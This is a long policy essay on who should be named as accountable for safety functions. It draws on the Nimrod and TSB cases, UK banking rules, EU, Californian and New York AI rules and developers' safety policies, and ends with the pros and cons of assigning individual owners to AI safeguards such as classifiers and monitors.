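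The Ministry of Defence had recently paid for a safety case that should have caught the danger. BAE Systems, the manufacturer, analysed the hazards. The ministry's Nimrod project team managed the work, and QinetiQ, a defence technology company, was the independent adviser. According to the review, BAE Systems left more than 40 per cent of the hazards "open" and more than 30 per cent "unclassified", and did not tell its customer how many remained. The project team had a fairly junior person manage the task and did not read the reports carefully. QinetiQ supported the sign-off without reading them. Each organisation could take comfort from the involvement of the other two.

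The project team leader was the named holder of a formal delegation of authority for the aircraft's airworthiness, but he lacked the knowledge that should have gone with it. He had passed the safety case down to less experienced people, and he relied on a contractor and an adviser whose work his team wasn't checking.

In a later speech to the oil and gas industry, published by the Judiciary of England and Wales as *“Piper 25” Oil & Gas UK Conference*, Haddon-Cave said that major reorganisation and funding cuts distracted the ministry between 2000 and 2005. The ministry then outsourced the safety case, which produced "a large amount of paper which said that the aircraft was safe". The consultancy fees for the second version were more than £3 million, according to Human Factors 101's *A failure of leadership, culture and priorities*. Such an expensive document could easily reassure people who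 had no time to read it.

Many of the review's 84 recommendations were about clarifying responsibility. The government accepted 80 of them, 62 in full and 18 in principle, according to slides by the Military Aviation Authority (2014), the regulator the government set up in response to the review. The duty holder structure made the commanders in charge of the flying personally responsible for risk to life, so they could no longer treat airworthiness as only the equipment team's concern. One of the four rejected recommendations was to rename safety cases "risk cases". The new name might have encouraged the people writing them to look for danger instead of collecting reassurance, but it probably would not have been enough to get the reports read.

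The MAA External Audit Panel, which reviewed the new regulator's work, found that duty holders fully understood the regulator's role and recognised its independence and authority. This is encouraging, but it does not show that they would notice a hazard such as a hot pipe near a fuel leak.

### The TSB migration

TSB is a British retail bank that had about 5.2 million customers in 2018. Over the weekend of 20 to 22 April that year, it moved its services from a computer platform run by its former owner, Lloyds, to a new one. The data arrived intact, but online, mobile and telephone banking failed for many customers, and branches also had problems. The disruption affected 1.9 million people, and TSB did not fully resolve it until December.

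The Prudential Regulation Authority fined Carlos Abarca, TSB's former chief information officer, £81,620, reduced from £116,600 because he settled early (*Final Notice*, 2023). This was the first enforcement action for a breach of the conduct rules that apply specifically to senior managers, according to Doyle Clayton's *PRA fines the former Chief Information Officer of TSB Bank* (2023).

Abarca's written responsibilities included designing and managing the migration. He was also responsible for TSB's relationship with its main supplier, SABIS, which was to build, test and operate the new platform. SABIS belonged to TSB's Spanish parent company, Sabadell, and Abarca had been chief executive of SABIS's Spanish arm before he joined TSB. SABIS relied on 85 subcontractors, with which TSB had no direct contracts. It regarded four of them as critical.

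TSB had warnings. It had moved a few services early, including cash machines and the mobile app, and each move ran into problems. In October 2017 Abarca and other executives reported that testing had missed some of the faults and that recovery had been too slow. That month the bank's chief risk officer told the board that TSB still could not understand its full exposure to risk from SABIS and its subcontractors.

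On 5 April 2018, SABIS wrote to Abarca that a few tests remained but that it was comfortable they would reveal no cause for concern. Only the day before, it had asked the critical subcontractors to confirm in writing that they were ready. Three had replied and the fourth did so on 10 April, but most of their confirmations listed tasks or tests still to finish.

Abarca then gave the board a signed statement, dated 17 April, on his department's readiness. In its only paragraph on the supplier, he stated that SABIS was prepared and that he was satisfied its confirmation "can be relied upon". The memorandum recommending the move ran to 972 pages, but the board's papers did not include the SABIS letter. On 18 April the bank decided to go ahead. Once it had switched, it had practically no way back to the old platform.

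### What "reasonable steps" meant

The rule that Abarca broke requires a senior manager to take reasonable steps to ensure that his part of the business complies with the regulator's requirements. In this case, they were the requirements on supervising outsourced work. The Prudential Regulation Authority did not require him to test the platform himself or to guarantee that it would work, and it accepted that his team could gather the evidence. It criticised him for several things that neither he nor his team had done:

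- TSB never formally reassessed whether SABIS could do the job after the early services ran into trouble.
- Nobody established whether SABIS had examined its subcontractors' confirmations critically or had simply collected them.
- Abarca knew that tests were outstanding when SABIS wrote its letter, but he did not ask for an updated confirmation before the decision on 18 April.
- He did not look at the outsourcing risks as a whole, including whether SABIS could deliver the services that had yet to move.

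The regulator described the assurances as partly statements of "good intention or expectation", not statements of fact about completed work. This distinction is probably the case's most useful lesson for other industries. Two weeks before a deadline, most suppliers will write that they expect to be ready. To find out whether they are ready, a customer has to ask which tests have finished and what the results were. An AI company that buys a misuse classifier should ask the same questions before relying on it with a new model.

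The regulator asked whether Abarca's conduct fell outside the range of reasonable responses for a chief information officer in his position, a test that allows for disagreement among competent people. The regulator may consider the size and complexity of the firm, and how well the manager arranged and monitored any delegation. The Prudential Regulation Authority's *Review of the Senior Managers and Certification Regime (SM&CR)* (2026) adds how long the person had been in the post and how much time there was to act. These factors probably did little to help Abarca's case, because he had been in the job for two and a half years and was managing a change that TSB could not reverse.

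The regulator based the fine on 15 per cent of his annual income of about £777,000. It made no finding that he had been dishonest or reckless, so a manager can face a substantial fine for failing to check something he honestly believed. His fine was in addition to the company's, as the regulator had already fined TSB £27 million, reduced to £18.9 million on settlement.

The case is limited evidence for named accountability. Abarca settled, so no tribunal tested the regulator's account. The direct causes were largely faults in configuration, capacity and coding, and the notice does not establish that asking SABIS tougher questions would have exposed them. Abarca had also been instrumental in postponing the migration from November 2017, which suggests he took at least some of the risks seriously.

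TSB also had a risk department, internal auditors, outside consultants who produced more than 40 reports, and a grid of questions for executives to answer with evidence before the switch. Abarca's written responsibilities made it easy to establish afterwards who should have questioned the supplier, but they did much less to make him question it before the switch, when customers needed him to.

### Whether the senior managers regime changed behaviour

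The Prudential Regulation Authority gathered evidence on the regime in 2019 and 2020. It reviewed regulatory data, surveyed its own supervisors, interviewed practitioners and sent a survey to a balanced sample of 140 firms. Among those who answered the main question, 94 per cent of 117 senior managers and 96 per cent of 119 firms' governance teams said the regime had meaningfully improved behaviour. About 70 per cent of supervisors said it helped them hold individuals to account.

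Reid points out in *Evaluating the outcomes of SMCR* that the sample covered less than 10 per cent of the 1,500 or so firms that the Prudential Regulation Authority regulates. That may not be a serious flaw, because a well-chosen sample of this size can describe the whole group fairly well. The bigger problem is that the regulator was asking the questions, and a bank manager has an obvious reason to tell his regulator that its policy is working. The Authority acknowledged this difficulty and advised "a degree of caution".

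The survey also had no comparison group. British banks faced other new rules after the financial crisis, including rules on bonuses, so a manager who thinks his colleagues have become more careful can't easily tell which rule caused the change.

Self-reports are better evidence about things that respondents can see directly. Some firms described clearer board responsibilities and better handovers when a senior person left, and there is little reason to doubt them. Such answers can show that people understand a regime and have changed their routines because of it, but not that fewer banks will fail or that the next computer migration will go better.

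The Banking Standards Board asked bank employees whether senior leaders in their organisation took responsibility, "especially if things go wrong". The share who agreed rose from 58 per cent in 2016 to 66 per cent in 2019. This is somewhat better evidence than self-assessment because the staff were judging their leaders. But the survey came to cover a wider group of people over those years, so part of the increase may come from asking different people.

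The administrative data are harder to interpret. Between 2014 and 2018, firms reported nearly 400 events that led them to reduce someone's bonus, but the figures did not show that the regime had made such cuts more common. In about four and a half years, the Authority received only 16 notifications of conduct breaches by senior managers, across roughly 7,850 senior management posts. It had never formally rejected a candidate. However, firms withdrew 98 applications in the year to September 2020, compared with 1,360 submitted, and some of those withdrawals may effectively have been rejections.

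Few people faced enforcement. The Authority had opened investigations into 26 individuals since January 2016, and most of the cases it had brought involved standards older than the regime. In the regime's first four and a half years, the Financial Conduct Authority opened 34 investigations and imposed one fine, according to Money Age's *Only 34 FCA investigations made in four and a half years*. A low count alone could mean either that the threat of punishment keeps managers careful or that they have little to fear.

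### The reforms of 2025 and 2026

In July 2025 the government and the two regulators began consulting on how to simplify the regime. HM Treasury's *Reforming the Senior Managers & Certification Regime* (2026) records their shared aim of halving the administrative burden while keeping individual accountability robust.

The first changes took effect on 24 April 2026, and one of them gives firms more time to replace a named person who leaves suddenly. Previously, a stand-in could cover the post for up to 12 weeks, and the regulator had to approve a successor within that time. Now the firm has 12 weeks to apply for approval of a successor, and the regulator has up to three more months to decide. The conduct rules for senior managers now also apply to the stand-in. Some firms asked for 24 to 26 weeks, but the Prudential Regulation Authority refused, partly because unfilled posts leave gaps in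 accountability.

In a larger set of proposals that followed on 22 October 2026, the regulators said they want to abolish the certification regime and let firms notify them of some senior appointments without seeking approval. The whole regime covers about 139,000 people and costs firms £434.5 million a year, and the Financial Conduct Authority expects that cost to fall by around 53 per cent, according to Katten's *FCA And PRA Consult On Phase Two Of SM&CR Reforms* (2026). The Prudential Regulation Authority expects to receive about 43 per cent fewer applications for approval. It would still approve chief executives, finance chiefs and chairs, as Legal 500's *Regulators Announce A Sea Change For SMCR* (2026) reports.

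Firms with many certified staff told the HM Treasury consultation that they carried out thousands of assessments a year without clear benefit, and several respondents called the certificate a formality. A minority defended certification because it encourages accountability below the top level. Some also worried that without a regulator's approval, firms might appoint unsuitable people under internal pressure. That worry seems reasonable, since an outside regulator can turn down a chief executive's favourite candidate more easily than a colleague can.

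The Prudential Regulation Authority would keep a narrower safeguard by requiring banks and insurers to take reasonable steps to ensure that people doing work that now needs a certificate are of good repute and integrity, according to the National Law Review's *SM&CR Phase 2* (2026). The proposals depend on a bill that the government introduced in May 2026. The consultations close on 22 January 2027, and the regulators hope to publish final rules by the end of June.

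The British regulators propose to remove much of the paperwork but keep the named senior managers, whereas the US Department of Energy kept most of the documents and removed the named engineer. Managers whose appointment a firm only reports to the regulator would have the same duties as those whom a regulator approves, according to A&O Shearman's *The End Of Certification?* (2026). Firms would no longer send revised statements of responsibilities to the regulators but would have to keep their own copies up to date.

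The proposals would also abolish the category of post that Abarca held, called "other overall responsibility", and move its duties to other senior managers. Responsibility for a bank's technology could pass to its chief of operations, whose role already covers internal operations and technology in some firms. A named person would still be accountable, but might have to answer for a wider area and know less about each part of it. Some respondents to the government's consultation similarly warned against cutting the number of senior roles too far.

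## Who must be named under AI laws and developers' policies

A regulator could not learn from any of the AI laws or codes described here who answers for a particular AI safeguard. The European Union's rules come closest, because they call for organisations to assign particular people to oversee an AI system or manage its risks. The laws in California and New York mostly require a developer to publish an account of how it governs itself. Britain's financial regulators, by comparison, will still know who answers for a bank's technology even if Britain merges some senior banking posts.

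### People who oversee high-risk systems in the EU

The EU's AI Act places extra duties on "high-risk" AI systems, such as software that ranks job applicants. Some duties fall on the provider, which develops the system, and others on the deployer, which uses it. A supermarket chain that buys and uses ranking software is a deployer, and the European Commission's *Article 26* requires it to assign human oversight to people with "the necessary competence, training and authority, as well as the necessary support".

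This rule requires the same person to have both knowledge and authority, which many organisations give to different people. A recruiter who oversees the software must understand it well enough to notice a bad ranking and have the power to do something about it. The chain itself must suspend use and tell the provider and the authorities without undue delay if it has reason to think the software may present a risk even when staff follow the instructions. A reactor operator has preset limits, but the chain has to decide for itself when a concern is strong enough to require these steps.

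The article refers to "natural persons" and lets the chain decide how to organise the work, so the chain doesn't have to choose a single overseer. It could have forty store managers each check the shortlist for their own shop. If the software began rejecting nearly everyone over fifty, each manager might see a few odd results, but none would see the pattern. The chain must also monitor the software's operation and keep its logs for at least six months. Somebody who read all the logs would probably notice the pattern, but the article does not specify who should read them.

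A contributor to IAPP, an association of privacy and AI governance professionals, warns that when teams have to document this oversight, they "point to an organizational chart and assume that is enough". A chart can show that the recruiter reports to the head of personnel, but not whether anyone has trained her or whether she could get the software switched off on a Friday evening.

The overseer can judge the system's rankings, but she also has no way to inspect the parts that the provider built. The European Commission's *Article 17* covers responsibility for those parts. It requires providers of high-risk systems to have a quality management system, including an "accountability framework" that sets out what managers and other staff are responsible for. The framework must cover every activity on the article's list, including testing, data management, risk management, control of modifications,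 monitoring after sale and the reporting of serious incidents.

The list is thorough, but it covers only activities. For example, a company might make insulin pumps with a learned component that catches dangerous doses. One manager controls the training data, another runs the tests, and a third collects complaints from hospitals. If the component starts to miss overdoses in small children, each manager may hold part of the evidence, and the company could satisfy the accountability framework without anyone combining that evidence.

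The article lets a provider scale these arrangements to its size, as long as it keeps the rigour needed to comply. Accountability may be clearer in small companies than in large ones. In a firm of ten people, one engineer might handle the data, the tests and the complaints, which would in effect make her the owner of the dose check, even if she were not formally named as such.

A new European standard, EN 18286, turns Article 17 into more detailed requirements. BSI, the British standards body, describes it as a practical basis for defining responsibilities. According to VDE, a German association for electrical engineering, the draft called for a compliance strategy that gives responsibility to top management and defines roles throughout the organisation. That would help a company decide who reports to whom, but a pump maker would still have to decide that someone should be responsible for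 the dose check.

Neither article applies yet. The EU postponed the high-risk rules through the Digital Omnibus on AI, published in the Official Journal as *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026). The law firm Cooley notes that it came into force on 27 July 2026. Under the amended *Article 113*, the rules apply from 2 December 2027 to uses listed in Annex III, which include recruitment, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products already covered by EU safety laws, such as medical devices. The August copy of the Act at artificialintelligenceact.eu shows that the Omnibus delayed the duty to assign competent overseers but did not change its wording. So in December 2026 the supermarket chain has another year to find its overseers, and the pump maker has about twenty months to write its framework.

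### Who owns the risk under the EU's code for advanced models

Different rules cover general-purpose models, the kind behind chatbots and AI agents. These rules already apply, and the European Commission has been able to enforce them since 2 August 2026. A developer can show that it complies by following a code of practice or in another way, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). The Commission says the code's chapter on safety and security concerns only the few companies whose models are advanced enough to pose what the Act calls "systemic risk".

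That chapter (European Commission, 2025) contains the most detailed division of responsibility in any of these AI rules. A signatory must define who is responsible for managing systemic risk at every level of the company, and the code describes an arrangement that is presumed adequate. In a large company, that arrangement works as follows.

A committee of the board, or another suitable independent body, oversees how the company manages risk. The executives who run research or products own the risks their work creates, and they delegate some of that ownership to the managers of particular research areas or products. Another executive, such as a chief risk officer, supports and monitors the whole process and cannot also run research or products. Someone such as the head of internal audit gives the board assurance that the measures are adequate, with help from outside auditors where appropriate.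 Smaller companies can use a simpler version, such as one with a single board member in place of the committee.

The head of research is a reasonable person to hold responsible for the risks of research because she can delay the next model, though she probably wants it to launch on time. A chief risk officer who discovers a problem has to persuade somebody else to act, while the head of research can tell her teams to stop. Because she has a conflict of interest, the code also requires a second executive who doesn't share it. The Department of Energy tried to solve the same problem within one job, by putting its system engineers outside operations but inside line management.

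At the lowest level, the code's model arrangement assigns ownership of risks by product and research area, which can leave a shared safety component without an owner. Suppose a developer uses one misuse classifier for its chatbot, its coding agent and the service it sells to other businesses. Each product has a manager who owns its risks. An update then makes the classifier much worse at recognising dangerous requests in Polish. Each manager may reasonably assume that the team that maintains the classifier is monitoring it. That team might be, but the model arrangement doesn't make it an owner of the risk. The code allows for a "cascading responsibility structure", so a signatory could name an owner for the classifier, but it doesn't have to.

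Closing this gap would take little work. Another part of the code requires signatories to keep a detailed description of the safety mitigations they have in place, which the EU's AI Office can request. A signatory should therefore already have a list of its safeguards and a list of its responsible managers. Neither requirement obliges it to write a manager's name beside each safeguard, but someone who knew who was responsible for what could do so in an afternoon. Someone who didn't know would learn that responsibility for some safeguards was unclear, which is important to find out.

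The code is better on resources, because it requires signatories' management bodies to oversee whether the people with these responsibilities get suitable staff, money, information and computing power. Computing power is a sensible addition to the usual list, because a classifier's owner needs chips to test it against a new model, and her colleagues want the same chips for training.

Signatories also promise to promote a healthy risk culture. The code's examples of good signs include staff saying in anonymous surveys that they are comfortable raising concerns, internal reports leading to suitable action, and no retaliation against people who give information to the authorities. The surveys cannot show whether the person who hears a concern is able to act on it.

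Incident reporting gives signatories an indirect reason to appoint owners for their safeguards. After a serious cybersecurity breach involving its model, a signatory normally has five days to send the AI Office a first report, which must describe the chain of events as far as the company knows it. Later reports must cover the root cause, including any safeguards that failed or were bypassed. If the company must first find out who understands the failed safeguard, it will lose some of those five days.

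### California, New York and the White House

California's SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026 (The National Law Review, *California Enacts SB 53*, 2025). According to the official digest reproduced in CalMatters' *SB 53* (2025), large developers must publish a framework describing how they approach catastrophic risk and send the state's Office of Emergency Services summaries of the risks from using their own models internally. The Brookings Institution lists internal governance systems among the law's requirements, but a developer can fully describe such a system without naming any individual.

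The law's protection for whistleblowers comes closer to addressing who should know about a problem. It covers certain employees who report a serious danger to the authorities, to their own manager or to a colleague who has "authority to investigate, discover, or correct the reported issue". An engineer who notices that a monitor has stopped reading commands needs to reach that colleague, but the law doesn't require the company to tell her who it is. It does require large developers to provide a way to report anonymously, which helps employees who fear for their jobs but is less useful for getting the monitor fixed quickly.

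An earlier version of the bill would also have required large developers to hire an independent auditor every year from 2030 to check whether they were following their own safety protocols, but the legislature removed that requirement. Stanford Law School's *California's "Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act" Gap Analysis* (2026) compared the final law with ten principles, including accountability and governance, and found only partial or vague alignment. California never committed to following the framework these principles come from, so the weak alignment partly reflects a difference in aims. The finding is still consistent with the law's text, which is mainly about disclosure.

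New York at first came closer to requiring developers to name people. The first print of its RAISE bill, on the State Senate's website, required each large developer's safety protocol to "designate senior personnel to be responsible for ensuring compliance". A summary on the legal site JD Supra lists the same duty in the Act as first enacted. The governor signed that version in December 2025 and an amendment in March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (Pozza, Scott and White, 2026). The amendment replaced the whole article before the original version took effect.

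The new text, also published by the New York State Senate, takes effect on 1 January 2027. Most of its duties apply to developers with annual revenues above $500 million, and it no longer mentions senior personnel. Developers must instead publish their approach to "instituting internal governance practices" to ensure that they follow their own frameworks. The law firm Morrison Foerster explains that the amendment brought the Act closer to California's, which may make it easier for companies to comply in both states. New York may therefore have dropped the duty to designate somebody because California didn't have one, rather than because anyone in New York had decided it was a bad idea. The policy tracking firm MultiState points out that the final Act also lacks outside audits and whistleblower protections.

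New York will still collect some names. Every large developer must file a disclosure statement with a new state office and renew it at least every two years. The statement must name a main contact, who receives the government's questions, and two substitutes. A company could comply by naming three lawyers who have never worked on its classifier. However, the office decides what else the statement must contain and can also make rules, as Pozza and colleagues observe. It may therefore be able to ask for the names of the people who look after the main safeguards without a new law.

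The Act could also make a developer's voluntary promise legally enforceable. A developer that fails to follow its own published framework violates the Act, and New York's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for each later one. If a developer wrote in its framework that every safeguard has a qualified owner, and then left a post empty for six months, the state could fine it. The risk of a fine makes the promise harder for busy managers to ignore than an internal policy, but it also gives a cautious lawyer a reason to advise against making it. Any penalty would fall on the developer, whereas British regulators could fine TSB's former chief information officer personally.

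The federal government has so far relied on a voluntary agreement. On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. It covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, according to the Associated Press's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026) and coverage in Forbes. A diligent committee could ask who is responsible for each safeguard, but no court can require it to do so.

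| Rule | What the organisation must do | What the responsibilities attach to | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, deployers | Assign oversight to competent people with authority | Each high-risk system in use | Applies from December 2027 or August 2028 |
| EU AI Act, providers | Write down the responsibilities of managers and staff | Activities such as testing and data management | Applies from December 2027 or August 2028 |
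| EU code of practice | Divide responsibility for risk among the board, executives and managers | The company, its research areas and its products | Voluntary way to comply with rules already in force |
| California SB 53 | Publish a safety framework and protect whistleblowers | The developer as a whole | In force |
| New York RAISE Act | Publish governance practices and give the state three contacts | The developer as a whole | Applies from 1 January 2027 |
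| White House Accord | Adopt internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee | The company as a whole | Voluntary |

### Model owners in banks and AI officers in defence

American banks have something closer to an owner for each system. They use statistical models to decide, for example, who gets a loan, and a faulty model can lose a lot of money before anyone notices. In 2011 two bank supervisors, the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, issued their *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management*. It gives each model an owner who answers for its use and performance. The owner makes sure that the bank has developed the model properly, uses it as intended and has had it validated.

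Validation means checking that a model works as it should. The guidance called for this to be done by people who had not built the model, did not use it and had no stake in whether it passed. Control staff were also to have the authority to restrict a model's use. Banks were to keep an inventory of their models, including the names of the people responsible for various aspects of development and validation. An AI developer could adopt nearly all of this for its classifiers with little change beyond the terminology.

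The guidance assigns ownership of models to the business units that use them, so in practice the "owner" may be a department rather than a person. It also assigns owners to models rather than to safety functions, so a developer that copied it exactly could still have nobody responsible for the software that acts on a classifier's score. Anyone who has to comply with the guidance should check whether the supervisors have replaced the 2011 text.

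The UK Ministry of Defence's directive on dependable AI, *JSP 936* (2024), provides for Responsible AI Senior Officers, each of whom answers for the responsible use of AI across a major part of the ministry. Because their remit is so broad, these officers resemble the airline's accountable executive more than the nuclear system engineer, and they too will depend on others to tell them whether a particular safeguard still works.

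### What the developers have published

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have each published a policy on severe risks from their models. All three deal mainly with the decision about whether a model is safe enough to train further or release. They are much clearer about who makes that decision than about who looks after the safeguards afterwards.

Anthropic's policy is the only one of the three built around a single designated post. Version 2.2 of its Responsible Scaling Policy (2025) made a "Responsible Scaling Officer" responsible for ensuring that the company carried out the policy. The officer approved decisions on training and release, oversaw resources, handled reports of violations, and told the board about serious cases. The officer and the chief executive jointly decided, after consulting others, whether a model's safeguards were sufficient. In October 2024 Anthropic publicly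 named Jared Kaplan, one of its founders, as the new officer.

Kaplan was also the company's chief science officer. A person in both jobs understands the models very well but also judges work he helped to direct. Under the EU's code, he could be an owner of risk, and another executive with no role in research or products should monitor how he managed it. Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026 as version 3.0, so the details of the post may have changed.

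Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), a Safety Advisory Group of senior staff reviews the evidence on a model's capabilities and safeguards and makes a recommendation. The chief executive, or somebody he designates, accepts or rejects it, and a board committee oversees the process, so it is clear who answers for a release. The group's members probably know more about the safeguards than the chief executive does, but they can only advise him. Axios reported in August 2026 that OpenAI planned to rewrite its safety rules after the Hugging Face incident, which would be a good opportunity to add owners for individual safeguards.

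The February 2025 version of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* sent plans for dealing with dangerous capabilities to corporate governance bodies, such as the company's AGI Safety Council, and named no individual. A council can bring together more expertise in biology, cybersecurity and machine learning than any one officer could have, but it is harder to reach in an emergency.

None of these versions assigned a named owner to each safeguard. Anthropic's officer came closest, but he was responsible for the whole policy, including the classifiers, the security of the model weights and the tests of dangerous capabilities. He could know that each safeguard had passed its last review but could hardly know whether a software update had disconnected one since then.

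People inside these companies may still be responsible for particular safeguards. Software companies commonly record which team maintains each piece of code and keep a rota of engineers to answer alarms. OpenAI had on-call staff who received the June alert, though its published framework doesn't describe their work. A developer may also have good reasons to keep some names private, since an attacker who wanted to disable a monitor could use them to work out whose password to steal.

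But an on-call rota is weak evidence that a safeguard has an owner. This week's engineer may know how to restart a monitor without knowing what it is supposed to catch or that its performance has been declining, and someone else will take over next week. A developer could show that its safeguards have owners without publishing any names. It could state that each safeguard has an owner, describe the owner's duties and powers, and let an outside auditor see the list. The auditor could then pick a classifier, call its listed owner and ask how well it had worked that month.

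## Choosing between one owner, a group and a senior executive

A company could list an engineer, a team or a vice president as a classifier's owner, and could defend any of these choices. Suppose an AI developer has twelve safeguards, including an activity monitor for its agents. It could divide responsibility for them in four ways.

### Four arrangements

The developer could appoint one engineer for each safety function. The best argument for this is that someone then follows the same system for years. If the monitor's weekly alarms drop from forty to thirty, a newcomer may think the agents are behaving better, but an engineer who remembers that the last drop followed a software update will check whether the monitor still receives every command.

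A team of six could instead share responsibility for all twelve safeguards. A team can watch a monitor day and night, including on holidays, and carry on when somebody leaves. It can also combine expertise in machine learning and network security, since few engineers know both well. Its members can catch each other's mistakes, such as a test that leaves out half of the commands.

The developer could also make one executive accountable for every safety function. She can stop the agents, hire engineers and decide who gets scarce computing power. Because she is responsible for all twelve safeguards, she has a reason to ask whether three of them depend on the same server. The board and the regulator also know whom to question.

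Or the developer could pair an engineer with an executive. The engineer is accountable for knowing and reporting the monitor's condition, and the executive for providing staff, money and computing power and for stopping the agents when necessary. Each is then accountable only for what they can control. If the engineer warns in March that the monitor can't keep up with the number of commands, and the executive waits until June to buy more chips, a reviewer can tell that the executive caused the delay. The arrangement can still fail if the executive mistakes the engineer's warning for a routine report, so they need to agree beforehand which reports require a decision and how soon.

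### The problem of many hands

A software update might leave the monitor unable to read the system's logs, as in the opening example. One programmer changes the format of the logs. A colleague approves the change without knowing that the monitor reads them. A third engineer wrote the tests two years ago, before the monitor existed, and a manager wants the update out by Friday. All four contributed to the failure, but none did anything that looks very bad on its own.

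The political theorist Dennis Thompson (1980) described the "problem of many hands" in *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials*. So many officials contribute to a government's decisions that it is difficult to hold any one of them morally responsible. People usually respond by blaming whoever is in charge or by blaming everyone, and Thompson thought both responses distort what responsibility means. He preferred to ask whether each person's act or omission helped cause the result, and whether they acted in ignorance or under compulsion.

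In *Designing Responsibility*, Thompson (2017) rejects the common excuse that someone else would have done the same thing. If it excused one official, it would also excuse every possible replacement, and nobody would be responsible. He also limits the excuse of ignorance. An executive who did not foresee that a particular programmer would change a particular log may still be responsible if she should have known that mistakes of that kind were likely, for example because her staff had strong incentives to finish quickly.

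Thompson concedes that the harm an organisation does can be far greater than anything its members did individually. He proposes designating people in advance to watch for flaws in how the organisation works and to make or recommend changes. If they neglect this, "we will know whom to blame", even when many others contributed to the disaster. These overseers should be independent and knowledgeable, which is hard because people often learn about an organisation from friends inside it.

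Thompson's argument is a good reason to decide beforehand who must notice a problem, but not to choose one person over a committee. His overseers can be individuals or groups, and they look after the design of a whole organisation rather than one piece of equipment. The case for a single owner also needs evidence about how people behave when they share a task.

### Diffusion of responsibility

People tend to feel less obliged to act when they believe others could act instead, an effect psychologists call diffusion of responsibility. In a 1968 experiment, John Darley and Bibb Latané had students talk over an intercom and played them a recording of a participant apparently having a seizure. Of the students who thought nobody else could hear it, 85 per cent reported the emergency before the recording ended, compared with 31 per cent of those who thought four others could hear. The Decision Lab's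 *Why do AI systems make responsibility feel like no one’s job?* applies the idea to an operator who sees something odd on a dashboard and assumes somebody would already have caught a serious problem.

Sharing can also reduce effort on duller tasks. In *Automation*, a report for NASA, the psychologist Linda Skitka cites a 1989 experiment in which people watched a computer screen for brief flashes. Those working in groups of three made more than twice as many errors as those working alone. The task is fairly similar to watching a monitor's figures for an unexplained dip.

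However, unlike a group of strangers, an engineering team has a leader who can tell each member what to do. If the leader assigns one member to check the monitor's feed every Monday and another to check the classifier, neither can easily assume that someone else is doing their check. Diffusion of responsibility is therefore a better argument against vague sharing than against teams. A team that avoids it by naming a person for each safeguard has, in effect, appointed owners.

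### Objections to a single owner

Naming one owner can leave a company too dependent on a person who may fall ill, resign or be asleep when the monitor fails. A qualified backup for each engineer solves this problem if the organisation has enough staff. Los Alamos had enough, but Livermore did not. The backup needs definite duties, such as taking over every fourth week, because two people who are vaguely responsible may each rely on the other.

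Failures between subsystems are a more serious problem. Nancy Leveson, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, argues in *Engineering a Safer World* (2011) that many accidents in complex systems happen without any component breaking. One of her examples is the Mars Polar Lander, which NASA lost in 1999. The most likely explanation is that the spacecraft's legs produced a brief signal as they unfolded, and the software registered this as a landing and cut the engines too early. The legs and the software both worked as their designers had specified. Leveson therefore treats safety as a problem of controlling how the parts of a system interact, and she counts the managers and regulators who set the conditions for the engineers' work among those parts.

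Two conscientious owners could cause a similar accident. The owner of a misuse classifier makes it less strict because customers complain about false alarms and she thinks the monitor will catch any harmful commands later. The monitor's owner saves computing power by skipping requests that the classifier has approved. Each change looks reasonable by itself, but together they let some dangerous requests through.

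Defining ownership by safety function helps, since someone who answers for "blocking dangerous requests" has to think about both safeguards. Owners can also review each other's changes. But these measures only partly address Leveson's concern, because some functions will still affect each other in ways their owners don't expect. A developer with a dozen safeguards probably needs another person or group to study how they work together.

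Another objection is that twelve owners and twelve backups would be expensive for a small developer. One engineer can look after several related safeguards, as the Department of Energy's old order allowed, but if she has too many she will know none of them well. It makes sense to assign owners first to the safeguards whose failure would do the most harm. A company that can't afford anyone to look after those should probably reconsider running the model.

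Everyone else may stop paying attention once a safeguard has an owner. Skitka found a similar effect when people shared a task with a machine. She asked 80 students to watch gauges and a map in a simple flight simulation, and gave half of them an automated aid that announced when to respond. The aid failed to announce six of the 100 events. Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of those six, compared with 0.18 among students without it. Students who agreed more strongly that the aid had let them offload responsibility tended to make more errors.

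Students who had the aid still did better overall, responding correctly to about 89 of the 100 events, against about 84 for the others. Similarly, an owner could make a safeguard more reliable overall while her colleagues become worse at noticing the problems she misses. The comparison is only suggestive, because the experiment involved a machine rather than a human owner. Still, a company should tell operators to keep reporting odd readings, and the owner should ask them what they have seen.

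### Two people and one machine

In a second experiment, Skitka tested whether another person would reduce such errors. She recruited 144 students, with 48 working alone and 96 in pairs. The automated aid now failed to announce six events and gave six wrong instructions. The students knew that the aid could be wrong and that their other instruments were always right.

On average, the students missed 1.85 of the six unannounced events and followed 3.25 of the six wrong instructions. Working in pairs made no significant difference to either figure. This is some evidence that adding a second person to watch does little by itself. But the second student also had to work through 75 multiplication problems, meant to imitate a co-pilot's other duties. A team might do better if someone on it had enough time to watch.

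Skitka also tried three kinds of training. Students who learned about the two types of error followed an average of 2.59 wrong instructions, compared with 3.84 among those with ordinary training, although they missed just as many unannounced events. Neither telling students that they must check the aid's instructions nor displaying the word "Verify" beside each one made a significant difference. A similar reminder on the screens of a company's operators is unlikely to help much.

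The EU's AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to enable overseers to be aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a system's output. However, *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (2025) points out that this tendency also depends on motivation and working conditions, which the organisation using the system controls. For example, a provider can train a supermarket's recruiters to question the system's ranking of applicants, but can't stop the supermarket from giving each recruiter 300 applications to check by lunchtime.

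### What happens when people expect to explain themselves

An owner may be useful partly because she expects to answer for the system. If so, people who expect to be questioned should make fewer errors. Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick tested this in 2000 with students in a similar simulation. Students who had to answer for their overall performance, or for the accuracy of their decisions, relied less on the aid when it was wrong, so they missed fewer events and followed fewer bad instructions.

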